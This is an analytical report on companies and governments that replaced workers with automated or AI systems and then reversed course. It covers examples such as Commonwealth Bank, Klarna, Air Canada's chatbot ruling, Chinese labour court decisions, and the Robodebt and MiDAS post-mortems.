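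Premature automation could be common in the technology industry, which had both the most announced job cuts and the largest hiring plans of any US sector in May 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *US Tech Layoffs Hit a Two-Year High in May* (2026).

Outsiders can test a company's explanation for job cuts only if the company says which system took over which tasks. Commonwealth Bank named a single voice bot, so its union could use call volumes to challenge the bank's claim. The Spokesman-Review reports that Block gave little detail about how its AI tools had made particular roles unnecessary. This is one reason Block's cuts are hard to classify.

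### The parts of a job that managers don't see

Honest managers can also misjudge how much of a job a system can do. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies often overlook the work people do outside their job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. Brooks Holtom of Georgetown University added that organisations don't spend enough time studying their workflows before they automate, and procedures for tasks as routine as bookkeeping are often poorly documented.

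Suppose the written procedure for paying invoices has three steps: match the invoice to the order, check the amount and approve the payment. The clerk also knows that one supplier tends to bill twice in December and that another will stop deliveries if a payment is a day late. The clerk pays invoices correctly and on time, so the manager has no reason to think the procedure is incomplete. An AI system can pass every test based on the three steps and still make expensive mistakes, such as paying the first supplier twice in December.

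The people who choose the system also tend to like AI more than the people who do the work. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) compared anonymous Glassdoor reviews by senior and junior employees in the same company, year and occupation, which rules out many other explanations for differences between them. Senior employees mentioned AI more often, wrote about it more positively and connected it with strategy and productivity. Junior employees were more negative and connected it with their skills, careers and workplace culture.

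Executives also seem to overestimate their employees' enthusiasm for AI. Keum and Wang cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31% of employees said they were. They also cite a Gallup survey in which 21% of senior leaders reported substantial productivity gains from AI, compared with 13% of employees. Executives may be generalising from their own work. Someone who spends much of the day reading reports can see an AI system summarise them well and conclude that it is ready for any task.

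This doesn't prove that junior employees judge AI more accurately, because they have more to lose from it and Keum and Wang don't claim to have shown cause and effect. But they usually know more about the exceptions in their own work, and threatening their jobs gives them less reason to share what they know. Ma found that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after their companies announced AI layoffs. A company that announces cuts before it has tested the system may therefore lose the cooperation it needs to get the system ready.

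### Can competition cause too much automation?

Economists have proposed several reasons why companies might automate too much even if they understand the technology. For example, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. If people do a task for $100 and software does it equally well for $97, a company displaces a worker to save only $3.

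So-so automation helps explain rollbacks because it leaves little room for error. If the company has underestimated the cost of the software by 4%, it is losing money. A system expected to do the task for $30 could cost twice that and still be worth keeping.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a different problem, which arises only if companies compete. Workers who lose their jobs spend less. A company that automates keeps the whole saving, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales. In the model, *N* identical companies each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves *s* in labour costs and removes *ℓ* from total spending on the industry's products, of which the company loses only *ℓ/N*. Tasks become harder to automate as the share rises, at a rate *k*. Each company does best by automating a share (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k* of its tasks,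 which is more than the share that would maximize the companies' combined profit, (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

In one of their examples, seven companies can use AI to do a task for 30 cents that costs $1 in wages. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income from other sources, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore saves 70 cents and reduces spending on those products by 35 cents, but the company that automates it bears only 5 cents of that loss. With *k* set to $1, each company automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. A monopoly would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss.

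Few real industries depend on their own workers for that much of their sales, so the example makes most sense if the "industry" stands for a large part of the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced workers on the scale their model requires. Their basic model also assumes that AI does each task as well as a person, so it can explain why companies automate too much but not why they automate too early. A company in the model would have no reason to bring workers back, because each automated task still saves it money.

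In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a company's best choice can depend on what it expects other companies to do later, whereas in *The AI Layoff Trap* automating is best whatever its rivals do. Companies automate if they expect others to automate and shrink the market, but organise themselves around people using AI if they expect the market to grow. The same technology can lead to either result, so a confident prediction that everyone will automate could help to bring that about.

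These models are recent and mostly theoretical, and none of the documented rollbacks clearly tests them. The evidence for over-optimistic forecasts and hidden work is more direct.

### When cutting early makes sense

Testing a system first also costs money, because the company gives up possible savings while it waits. Suppose a company is deciding whether to automate a department. Over two years, automation will save $10 million a year if it works and lose $8 million in total if it fails. A six-month trial costs $1 million, and the savings can't start until the trial ends.

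Let *p* be the chance that the system works. If the company cuts jobs at once, it gains $20 million with probability *p* and loses $8 million otherwise, so cutting at once is worth 20*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 28*p* − 8, in millions of dollars. If it runs the trial first, it saves money for only 18 months but can drop the system if the trial fails, so this option is worth 15*p* − 1. The two options are equal when *p* is about 0.54. Above that, the company does better on average by cutting at once.

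If the system has a 60% chance of success, for example, cutting staff at once is worth $8.8 million and trying the system first is worth $8 million. If 100 companies in this position all cut at once, about 40 will fail and may have to bring people back. Anyone who studied only those 40 would conclude they had been reckless, even though they had made the better choice.

The break-even point depends heavily on the details. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

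| Change to the example | Chance of success above which cutting at once is better |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Failure costs $16 million | 71% |
| Failure costs $2 million | 14% |
| The trial takes three months | 67% |
| The trial misses half of the systems that will fail | 33% |
| The system is 10 percentage points more likely to work after six months | 65% |

The most important factor in these examples is how much harm a failure would do, which depends on how easily the company can get people back. A company that has only stopped renewing a contract with an outside call centre can sign another one, but it will find it much harder to replace engineers who left with decades of unwritten knowledge. The same optimism about AI can therefore justify an early cut in one department and not in another.

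The last row reflects the speed of AI progress, which *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) examines in more detail. In its model, a company that deploys AI immediately can't recover the cost and benefits from only part of any later improvement, because it has built its operations around an older system. A company that runs a pilot spends less, learns how to use the technology and can still decide against deploying it. A company that waits commits no money but learns nothing about using AI in its own work. Rapid progress can therefore be a reason to start testing early but delay job cuts.

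An overconfident manager can follow a reasonable rule and still make a bad decision. A manager who thinks the chance of success is 70% will cut staff at once. If the true chance is 40%, that choice is worth $3.2 million on average, while a trial would have been worth $5 million. A project can fall short of its expected return and still save money, so IBM's finding that 25% of AI initiatives met expectations doesn't show that companies should nearly always run a trial. The figure also describes projects from 2025 and earlier, when AI was much weaker.

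The calculation includes only the company's money. The $8 million doesn't include the losses of workers whose jobs are cut, which occur even if the system works. With those losses included, a cut that is a good bet for the company can be a bad one overall.

An early job cut is better judged by what the company could have found out beforehand, and how easily, than by whether it later reversed the decision. Before Commonwealth Bank declared 45 of its staff's jobs redundant, it could have checked whether they were answering fewer calls. The bank already had the phone records, so this would have taken far less work than a six-month trial.

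## What makes a company roll back automation?

An automated system can fail for a long time before anyone with the power to stop it does so. Commonwealth Bank misjudged how many calls its staff would have to answer, but it restored the 45 jobs only when a tribunal hearing was days away. Oregon officials spent four years piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment, then halted it two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story, according to Johnson and colleagues.

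A failure may also never lead to a rollback, since an employer whose software rejects good applicants may never have cause to look into it. Companies may bring back human workers even without a new failure. X announced 100 new moderators days before its chief executive was due to testify to the US Senate, without saying that its software had got worse. The reasons companies give for a rollback often describe only what finally made managers act. "Customers complained", for example, does not explain what the system was doing wrong. Two companies with equally bad chatbots may behave differently because only one has a union or appears in a viral video.

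### Five kinds of failure

A chatbot can raise average customer satisfaction while serving people with hard problems badly. Suppose 95% of customers have simple questions and rate human agents 4.4 out of 5, while the other 5% have hard questions and rate them 4.0. A chatbot answers the simple questions faster, which raises that group's rating to 4.6, but the other group's rating falls to 2. The overall average still rises, from 4.38 to 4.47. Something like this may have happened at Klarna, whose chief executive complained of lower quality while satisfaction scores stayed level. Brooks Holtom of Georgetown University told Bussewitz that customer service often requires someone to judge how serious a complaint is and then be creative within set limits, a combination he thinks is hard for machines.

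**Measures that hide unsolved problems.** A manager can uncover a misleading average by looking at each type of case separately, but only if the company recorded whether it solved the problem. Commonwealth Bank, for example, reported that its voice bot had reduced calls, while its staff said call volumes were rising.

**Some errors bind the company.** When a chatbot gives a useless answer, the company usually has to pay for another conversation. But if a system makes a promise or an offer, the company may have to honour it, and the loss can be hundreds of times larger. When homeowners accepted Zillow's overpriced offers, Zillow bought their homes at those prices.

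**Supervision takes more work than planned.** A company might expect checking the AI's work to take 10% of the time people used to spend on a task, and expect staff to redo one task in ten. It would then need about 20% of its original labour. If checking takes 40% of the time and staff redo three tasks in ten, it needs 70%, and the price of the software may use up the remaining saving. In an early McDonald's voice-ordering trial, staff had to step in on about a fifth of orders.

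**AI can cost more to run than it saves.** Suppliers often charge by usage, so a system that rereads long documents or retries failed steps can cost far more than it did in a trial. If a person handles a case for $2 and the AI costs $2.50 instead of the expected 50 cents, the company spends 50 cents more on each case than it would with a person.

Public examples of this last failure are scarce. Chappidi and Singh mention Alpaca, a Stanford language model that critics said spread misinformation. A spokesperson explaining why the university had abandoned it cited only the cost of maintaining it. But Alpaca was a research project that hadn't taken over anyone's job, so it is weak evidence about companies.

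A high bill is also unlikely to make a company give work back to people, because the company can first try a cheaper model or use the system less. The AI's trouble with hard cases is a better reason. The company can send those cases to people and keep using the AI for the easy ones, which costs less than withdrawing the system and reduces the harm to the customers the AI serves worst.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

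Chappidi and Singh looked for the causes of abandonment in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field describing the organisation's response for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. They excluded 52 because the case didn't involve an AI system or the organisation had not really abandoned it. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases (85%), the organisation abandoned the system after deploying it.

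They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. These practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. The table shows how many cases involved each type of reason. Most cases had more than one.

| Reason | Incident database (91 abandoned) | Survey (12 abandoned) | Survey (5 continued against the practitioner's judgement) |
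|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 6 | 2 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems in development | 26 | 11 | 3 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Chappidi and Singh give slightly different counts for the database, including 10 rather than 3 for organisational dynamics, but the pattern is the same. About half of the 81 cases with ethical concerns involved bias or discrimination, and about half involved privacy and security. Of the 26 with development problems, 23 involved poor performance in a pilot or in regular use.

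The category "stakeholder feedback" nearly separates what prompted an organisation to act from what had gone wrong. It covers pressure from users, employees, campaigners and journalists, including cases in which an organisation took a known concern seriously only after they raised it. Of the 91 cases, 81 involved ethical concerns and 48 involved feedback, so at least 38 involved both. In those cases, the ethical concern may describe what was wrong, and the feedback may explain why the organisation acted when it did.

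Ethical concerns dominate the database partly because of how cases get into it. Suppose organisations drop 1,000 AI systems in a year, 950 because they work badly or cost too much and 50 after a scandal. If reporters write about 2% of the first group and 80% of the second, a database built from their articles will contain 19 quiet failures and 40 scandals. Scandals would make up about 68% of the entries but only 5% of the abandoned systems. Even when reporters cover a system, they will tend to miss the internal reasons for dropping it, because public anger is easier to see than budget discussions.

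The survey avoids that problem but has others. The researchers recruited through professional networks and covered only 12 systems. Just one, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, had been deployed. Most of the others were still in development, so they had not yet taken over anyone's work. Four teams had trouble getting reliable correct answers to test their systems against. A company that has already cut staff and launched a chatbot has overcome many of these development obstacles and faces different ones.

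Neither group closely resembles the companies that have handed work back to people. Chappidi and Singh also excluded organisations that changed a system and kept using it, such as HireVue after it dropped facial analysis. By that standard they would have excluded Klarna and Ford too. Their results are evidence that performance, money and internal politics matter much more than news reports suggest, but they aren't a reliable measure of how often each one causes a rollback.

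One of the five systems that survived was built to extract details from leases. A practitioner warned the client that it might invent information, but the client wanted a product with AI in it first. Most of the practitioners said their organisations had no specific process for deciding whether to build or abandon a system. If nobody is responsible for asking whether a system should continue, the organisation may not consider it until there is a complaint, a budget cut or a lawsuit.

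### How outside pressure builds

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 public campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, 16 of them outside the United States. In 24 cases, at least one organisation had abandoned the algorithm by the time they wrote up the study. Many of the algorithms belonged to governments rather than companies, and some used hand-written rules rather than machine learning.

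They divide the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing altogether:

1. **Discovery:** People learn that an algorithm exists or that it may be harmful. The city of Pittsburgh had been trying out predictive policing for more than a year before a report revealed it to the public.
2. **Diagnosis:** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and home care nurses estimated how a planned algorithm would affect the care of 1,200 patients.
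3. **Dissemination:** Critics publicise what they have found through the press, social media or protests.
4. **Dialogue:** The organisation responds, sometimes with a denial. When an activist published the advice she had received from the eating disorder chatbot Tessa, an executive at the charity accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation.
5. **Decision:** The organisation repairs the algorithm, abandons it or leaves it alone, or a court or legislature decides for it.
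6. **Death:** The organisation stops using the algorithm and has to deal with its effects. After students protested, British exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with grades based on teachers' assessments.

The exam boards' decision was a full rollback, because people took over the judgement and the boards corrected past results. Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm after using it did not reconsider the decisions it had already made.

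Owners dropped most of the abandoned algorithms by choice, though often only after public criticism. Court challenges took much longer. After an algorithm cut the home care budgets of people in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affect whether a campaign succeeds and how long it takes. Campaigns moved faster if the people affected used the product directly, since they knew it existed and could often refuse to use it. Early public notice also helped, as did access that let outsiders test the algorithm. Press coverage and viral posts were often turning points. Laws that banned a type of algorithm outright worked faster than lawsuits under older laws.

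The last two factors concern what the owner stands to lose. An organisation that adopted an algorithm to cut spending may see the cuts as a success even when critics object to them. An algorithm is also harder to remove once other work depends on it. When a court ruled against the algorithm Arkansas used to allocate home care, officials had to set up a new process in a hurry. A company that has dismissed the people who used to do the work is in a similar position.

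These factors help explain why NEDA took Tessa offline within a day while disputes over hiring software last for years. Tessa was a separate product, and anyone could test it and post its replies. Job applicants often don't know that software has screened them, and they can't test it.

The researchers compared timelines and did not test the factors statistically, so the evidence for each factor is only suggestive. For example, press coverage may speed up abandonment, or reporters may choose cases where the harm is already most obvious. The researchers also chose cases partly because they were well documented, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. An algorithm dropped in one place may still be used elsewhere. The company behind the policing software PredPol changed its name a month after the Los Angeles police dropped the software, and continued selling to other cities.

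### Air Canada's chatbot

A single persistent customer can put outside pressure on a company, even without a campaign. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes one such case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto.

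Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not claim the discount after travelling. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights in both directions and applied for a refund within a week of the first booking. Three months later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

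Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

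The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on its bereavement page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the discounted price with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

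That is a trivial amount for an airline, but far more than a chatbot saves in one conversation. If the chatbot saved $5 per conversation, this one wrong answer cancelled the savings from about 160 of them, before counting the staff time spent on the dispute.

A human agent could have made the same mistake, and the airline would normally have been responsible for that too. But a badly informed employee misleads only the customers they serve, while a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Most of those customers will never sue, so a company can break many promises and face very few claims, which makes the problem easy to ignore.

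The ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not lead to a known rollback. The representative said that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which would be a repair rather than a rollback. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence about the accuracy of generative AI. The case matters because the tribunal rejected a defence that would have made automation cheaper for companies. If companies must keep their chatbots' promises, they have a stronger reason to let people handle questions about refunds and other money they might owe.

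### Chinese rulings on workers replaced by AI

In China, courts and arbitration panels have awarded compensation to workers whose employers dismissed them because AI could do their jobs. Chen and Qin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* describes the cases in Beijing and Hangzhou. The amount in the Hangzhou case comes from Sina's *以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗* (2026). China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) covers the Guangzhou case. 水母网, a news site in Yantai, covers the most recent case in *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工 法院：用人单位构成违法解除劳动合同* (2026).

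| City and date of publication | The worker's job | What the employer did before the dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, December 2025 | Collecting map data by hand | Closed the department and said the two sides could not agree on new terms | Arbitrators awarded compensation |
| Hangzhou, April 2026 | Checking the output of language models | Offered a lower position with a 40% pay cut | About 260,000 yuan |
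| Guangzhou, June 2026 | Graphic design | Discussed only severance pay | About 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 already paid |
| Yantai, November 2026 | Cashier in a finance department | Judged the worker unfit for other vacancies before any talks | 78,000 yuan on top of the severance already paid |

All four employers relied on the same provision of China's Labour Contract Law. It lets a company dismiss a worker, with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, if the objective circumstances behind the contract have changed so much that the parties can no longer carry it out. The company must first have tried and failed to agree on new terms with the worker.

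The dispute over the first condition is about whether a company chooses to adopt AI or is forced to by outside events. Guidelines in Beijing define a major change as an unforeseeable event outside the employer's control, such as a natural disaster or a relocation forced by government policy. The Beijing authorities reasoned that the mapping company had chosen to switch to AI, so it could not pass the risk on to its employee. The employee, Liu, had joined in 2009, when few people could have predicted how AI would change mapmaking. If the switch was an ordinary business risk even for Liu's employer, a company that hires someone today will find it very hard to argue that AI was unforeseeable.

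An employer could reply that it must automate to stay in business if its competitors do. The Guangzhou court left room for that argument. Its judge, Chen Shiyuan, said such cases have no single answer, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了* (2026). A court must consider whether AI's takeover of a particular job in a particular industry has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The rulings are therefore narrower than the headline on Chen and Qin's article and don't ban companies from replacing workers with AI.

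The employers also failed to meet the second condition. The Hangzhou court did not consider a job with a 40% pay cut a reasonable offer. In Guangzhou, the company still employed designers for whole projects, and the dismissed designer, Wei, said he would have accepted such a job. The company claimed to have offered him one orally but had no proof. The Yantai company told its cashier, Kang, that it would not pursue a transfer, which undermined its claim to have negotiated.

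The Yantai court also wanted proof that the new system had made Kang's job unnecessary. The company's contracts and resolutions showed how it had decided to reorganise, but not that the technology required it to abolish the job. Such scrutiny makes it risky for an employer to blame AI for a cut made for other reasons.

### What the rulings cost employers

An employer in China that dismisses a worker unlawfully owes twice the normal severance pay, so a company that has already paid severance owes roughly the same amount again. Wei's employer had paid him a little over 8,000 yuan in place of a month's notice. If that was his monthly wage, the extra 35,000 yuan was about four months' pay. The Hangzhou award was about ten times the worker's former monthly salary of 25,000 yuan.

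A company that is sure its AI can do the job may accept those amounts. If software did all of the Hangzhou worker's tasks at little cost, his employer would recover the compensation in less than a year. The penalty is more likely to discourage job cuts that save little or depend on a doubtful forecast, which are also the cuts companies are most likely to reverse.

None of the reports describes an employer taking work back from AI or reinstating the worker. The rulings mainly encourage companies to transfer and retrain people before dismissing them. A company that does this keeps employees who know the old work, which would make a later rollback easier.

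The Chinese government wants employers to notice the Hangzhou ruling. It has a special designation as a model for later cases, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Jiang Xiaotong, the worker's lawyer, said people were now far more willing to use the law to defend their rights. But the government is also pressing companies to adopt AI as widely as possible.

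It is unclear how many workers will benefit. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, said in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Workers may also have to go through several proceedings to win. Arbitrators rejected Wei's claim before two courts upheld it, and the Hangzhou worker won in arbitration but then had to defend that win through two rounds of litigation.

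### How consultation gives unions a lever

Many countries require employers to consult staff or their representatives before making certain kinds of job cuts. In the European Union, for example, an employer planning collective redundancies must give workers' representatives its reasons in writing and consult them to try to reach an agreement. These duties can change the outcome, although they don't usually let a union veto the cuts.

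Consultation requires an employer to explain its reasons while the people who do the work are still there to check them. Phone staff at Commonwealth Bank did this when the bank said its bot had reduced calls. Without consultation, managers who have already promised a saving might have little reason to ask the staff.

A union can also win by showing that the company skipped a required consultation, without proving that the AI works badly. This is much easier, because outsiders rarely have the data to show that a system makes too many mistakes. In Yantai, the company's own union objected in writing to Kang's dismissal because the company had not held the required consultation. The court cited the objection as one of its reasons for ruling the dismissal unlawful. The objection was particularly damaging because the company could hardly treat it as an outsider's complaint.

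Delay gives the union further bargaining power. Each month of talks or litigation postpones the savings and allows more time for the company's forecast to prove wrong. At Commonwealth Bank, call volumes stayed high during the dispute, which made the bank's original claim harder to defend. If calls had fallen, the delay would have strengthened the bank's case.

Labour protections work best for employees whose jobs a company openly plans to cut. They are much weaker if the company shrinks by not replacing people who leave, because there may be no dismissal to challenge. Contractors, such as Klarna's customer service agents, may have no right to be consulted by the client whose software replaces them. An employer can also close a service, as NEDA did with its helpline soon after the staff voted to unionise.

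## What do post-mortems say about governing AI deployments?

Companies publish very little about why an AI deployment failed, and most of their accounts are a few sentences from an executive. Two government cases are far better documented because investigators and courts could compel officials to hand over documents and answer questions. These are Australia's Robodebt scheme and MiDAS, a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud. Both are good evidence of what can happen when an organisation removes a human check and ignores the warnings that follow. They don't show what modern AI can do, because both systems followed simple fixed rules rather than learning from data.

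### What companies admit and leave out

| Company | What it admitted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna | It gave cost too much weight, and service quality suffered | How far quality fell, and how much of the fall was due to the chatbot rather than outsourcing |
| Commonwealth Bank | It was wrong to call 45 roles redundant | Which "business considerations" it had overlooked, and its call figures |
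| Zillow | It could not forecast house prices accurately enough | The automatic increases it had added to its analysts' valuations |
| Ford | It expected too much from AI and lost engineers before they had passed on their knowledge | Which faults the AI missed, and why the engineers left |
| Syndio | It wrongly assumed that the remaining staff would accept bigger jobs | Whether AI took over any of the work of the economist it later rehired |

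These executives mostly described what they had wrongly believed. They gave little detail about who had approved the decision, what figures that person had seen or whether anyone had objected. A fuller admission could embarrass colleagues or help someone suing the company.

Besides the number of calls, Commonwealth Bank may have overlooked that at least one of the 45 employees it planned to dismiss had been correcting its AI. TechNews reports that Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years, had recently been helping to train its customer service chatbot, Bumblebee. When the chatbot couldn't answer a question, Sullivan and her colleagues took over, wrote the correct answer and used it to improve the system. The bank's statement doesn't reveal whether managers knew this when they chose which roles to cut.

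### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Pilots began in 2015, and the government stopped using the scheme's central method in November 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, later obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview of what went wrong.

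The Department of Human Services compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but employers often gave only a total for the year. If someone didn't explain a difference between the two records, or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the period it covered.

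In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. The system averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and records her income as A$1,000 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 a fortnight while on benefits, or A$5,850 in total. She owes nothing, but with a 10% penalty she is billed A$6,435.

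Officials had compared the same records for years, but only to decide which cases to look into. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting each recipient and, if necessary, asking employers for details. Robodebt was meant to deal with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without staff.

People now had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, even though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated debts and notified people, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

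The government had plenty of warning:

- **2014:** Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging.
- **2015:** In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Most people would therefore end up with debts based on averaging, but nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the full launch.
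- **2016–17:** The department went from a test with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. News reports of false debts followed within months, and a national welfare body wrote to the minister about the errors.
- **2018:** An outside law firm's draft advice was that averaging was not permissible. The department that had asked for the advice never had it finalised and didn't act on it.

Tribunal members also cancelled individual debts because averaging couldn't prove that a person had been overpaid. The department corrected those cases and kept using averaging on everyone else.

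Some of the work went back to humans anyway, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. This raised the cost of the scheme without correcting the debts, since the staff were there to help people through a process that still relied on averaging.

Two court cases forced the government to stop raising debts based on averaging alone. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. It also wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The government had expected the whole welfare package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

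The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It recommended that agencies using automated decisions give people a clear way to seek a review, explain the process in plain language and publish the rules so that experts can check them. It also wanted a public body with the power to audit such systems.

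The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some of them only in principle. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such schemes.

### How MiDAS turned missing replies into fraud

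Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013. People the agency had accused of fraud sued in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, where a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system used "logic trees", fixed sequences of questions in which each answer determines the next step.

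When an employer's records conflicted with a person's claim, MiDAS sent them a questionnaire. People had 10 days to reply if they received messages electronically and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the logic tree led to a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

The agency told one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 in benefits and added a $28,380 penalty. It had posted the questionnaire to her online account nearly a year after her benefits ended, when she had little reason to check it. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency sent her notices to her old address. It then took nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages.

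MiDAS, which came before Robodebt, also relied on averaging. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency spread a person's wages evenly over three months and concluded that the person had been working while claiming benefits. This averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one group of cases, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

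The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS only suggest decisions and that an examiner review each one. The agency instead let the system issue many decisions by itself, usually at night. CSG's design would have favored the computer's suggestions, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject them. CSG had also recommended spreading earnings and making staff less reluctant to find fraud.

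After the scandal, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 decisions made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

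In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone, and MiDAS could not distinguish mistakes from deliberate deception.

The lower reversal rate suggests that investigators prevented some errors, though they may have handled different kinds of cases. A reversal rate of 44% is still far too high. One likely reason is that staff could use the same logic trees as the computer. If the rule is that a missing reply means fraud, a person who follows it will reach the same wrong answer.

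Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that his advice against the fraud logic trees "went unheeded". The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the system's automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015 after staff told her it was finding fraud too often, according to a later opinion by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The next month, she was still arguing with the US Department of Labor, which said federal rules didn't allow automated fraud decisions.

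The agency rolled back MiDAS only partly, returning fraud decisions to trained staff and keeping the rest of the system. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer identified. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million and that a judge approved a separate $20 million settlement in early 2024. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that two officials, Geskey and Moffett-Massey, were immune from the remaining claims against them (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, FindLaw).

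### Practices that several cases support

Post-mortems are a biased source of advice because people write them after failures. Companies that did well have little reason to publish one, whether they took precautions or skipped them. The cases can show that trouble followed when a practice was missing, but not how much the practice would have helped.

**Studying the whole job before cutting it** has the broadest support. This means watching the work long enough to see the exceptions, asking staff what they do that isn't in the written procedure, and checking which of those things the system will do. Robodebt automated the comparison of two income records but dropped the phone calls and file checks that established whether a difference meant anything. Ford's Charles Poon similarly admitted that the company had not given the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers "as much attention as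 we should have," as quoted by Motor1.

Surveys suggest that this mistake is common. TechNews reports that among US managers who told Robert Half they had restored roles cut because of AI, 40% said AI couldn't replace employees' inside knowledge, and 38% said they had underestimated how much human checking it would need. The Royal Commission recommended consulting frontline staff while designing a new programme, when their objections can still change it.

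**Measuring solved problems** means counting the results the work is meant to produce rather than the amount of activity. In customer service, a company could count a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't raise it again within a month, and then phone a random sample of customers to check. Robodebt's managers had a savings target, but a debt counted towards it whether or not the person owed the money.

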